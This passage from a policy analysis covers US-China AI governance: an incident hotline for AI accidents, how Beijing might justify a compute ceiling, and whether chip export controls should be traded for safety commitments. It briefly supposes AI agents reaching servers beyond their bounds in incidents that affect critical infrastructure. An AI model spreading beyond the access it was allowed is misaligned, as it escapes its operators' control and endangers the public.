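Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Beijing would probably much prefer a channel limited to accidents. It has denied American hacking charges for years, and a message that someone in China had used AI for an attack would sound like a confession. But officials may not know for days whether an incident was deliberate, and a warning would help most during those days. Sisson thought both presidents should hear quickly about any incident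 that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Xi could not easily leave such an incident to a ministry.

Triolo expected the channel to need its own technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. This would help Beijing politically, because engineers can tell each other which servers an agent has reached without discussing who was at fault, a question diplomats would find hard to avoid.

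Triolo also thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but would last only if the two governments protected sensitive information. Beijing has two reasons to worry about disclosure. An American official might describe a Chinese warning on television, as Wilbur Ross boasted about ZTE in 2018, and Beijing might then decide not to send another. A warning could also reveal how capable a Chinese model was, and American officials could cite that to support tighter export controls. Both risks would be smaller if the governments agreed to keep warnings confidential and use them only to deal with the incident.

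Even with a hotline, a call may go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Taking a call from Washington during a public quarrel can look weak. An accident would probably be easier to discuss, especially if the first call concerned an American AI model.

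### What Beijing would have to say about a compute ceiling

Neither government has proposed a compute ceiling. After the September summit Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. But suppose that a serious accident changed his mind, and that both countries agreed on the same maximum amount of compute while Washington kept its chip controls. Chinese officials would have four main ways to explain this to the public:

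- The limit is equal. Readers would ask what that was worth if Washington would not sell China the chips to reach it.
- The limit prevents a disaster. Xi has already said that AI must always stay under human control, so officials could quote him. But the Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering. It would need new evidence of danger, preferably an accident that people in China already knew about.
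- China proposed it. State media could credit Xi or the UN, though critics could quote China's own 2023 initiative against the ceiling.
- The limit helps China catch up. Trump has supplied this argument himself, because he resisted a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China do so. A Chinese editor could quote him with pleasure. However, the chip controls exist to stop China from catching up.

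The disaster explanation is the best of these because it does not depend on the chip controls being fair. It would still be hard to maintain for long, because a reader might ask why the Americans may keep nine times as much compute as China if it is too dangerous for China to have more.

Much would also depend on what the ceiling limited. A cap on the size of a single training run would affect only the few companies that build the largest models. Factories, hospitals and local governments could keep using the models they already had, so officials could say that the plan to spread AI through the economy was unaffected. A cap on the country's total compute would affect these users as well as the companies, and would make the 10-trillion-yuan target for AI industries harder to reach. The officials whom Beijing judges by such targets would then have their own reasons to object, whatever the newspapers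 said about safety.

If Washington sold China chips up to the ceiling, Beijing could tell its public that it had accepted a limit on the most dangerous models and got the blockade lifted in return.

### Safety cooperation without shared compute

Lizzi Lee asked in the Los Angeles Times what safety cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's compute. For Bessent's agenda, the restrictions should be a fairly small obstacle, because China does not need Nvidia's best processors to report an accident or explain how it tests a model. A shortage of compute may still make the tests less thorough, since thorough testing means running a model many times, and a company short of chips will be tempted to save them for paying customers. Washington could offer computing time for safety tests, but it would have to make sure nobody used it for training.

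Lee's question has no good answer when the commitment is a capability limit, because Washington would be asking China to restrain itself voluntarily in a field where the United States was already trying to hold it back by force.

Some Chinese public figures want Washington to move first. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, discussed the remote-access rule and said the United States had to take concrete steps to address the negative factors it had introduced. Xie said in his May interview that he hoped Washington would completely remove its tariffs and "other restrictive measures".

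Beijing has not made easing US chip controls a condition for talking about AI safety. It agreed to the incident channel while Washington's earlier controls were in force, and Xi called for cooperation on AI risks three days after the newest one. The demand therefore seems to be mostly a complaint when commitments carry little political risk at home, but it would probably become a real condition for disclosure or a compute ceiling.

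Americans have a serious objection to easing chip controls in exchange for safety commitments. An AI accident could hurt China as badly as any other country, so Beijing should take precautions for its own sake, and easing the controls would reward it for doing so. Chinese officials might also learn to delay safety measures until Washington offered something for them. If Beijing later broke its promise, it would still have the chips. According to Rediff, Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

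The objection is convincing for the incident channel, which is useful to both countries and which Beijing accepted without getting any chips. It is much weaker for a compute ceiling. China would be giving up a chance to catch up, partly for the benefit of everyone else, and Washington would want the promise for America's own safety, so offering chips in return would be a trade rather than a reward. Still, given the chips' military uses, that might be too much to offer.

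Each government would also have to defend the bargain at home, and what one said could undermine the other's case. An American president would be tempted to tell Congress that the chip controls had forced China to accept a limit, which would make the limit look like surrender in China. Xi would be tempted to say that he had broken the blockade, and Congress might then block the chip sales. In 2025 the two governments avoided some of this trouble in their dispute over rare earths by suspending their measures separately and saying little about why. That would be harder with a ceiling on compute, because both would have to explain why AI had become too dangerous to develop as before.

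George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thought the two governments might want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, Ng reported. Applied to AI, his advice would mean letting the incident channel handle a few real accidents before anyone tried to trade chips for limits. That could take years, which the two governments may not have if Amodei is right about swarms of agents.
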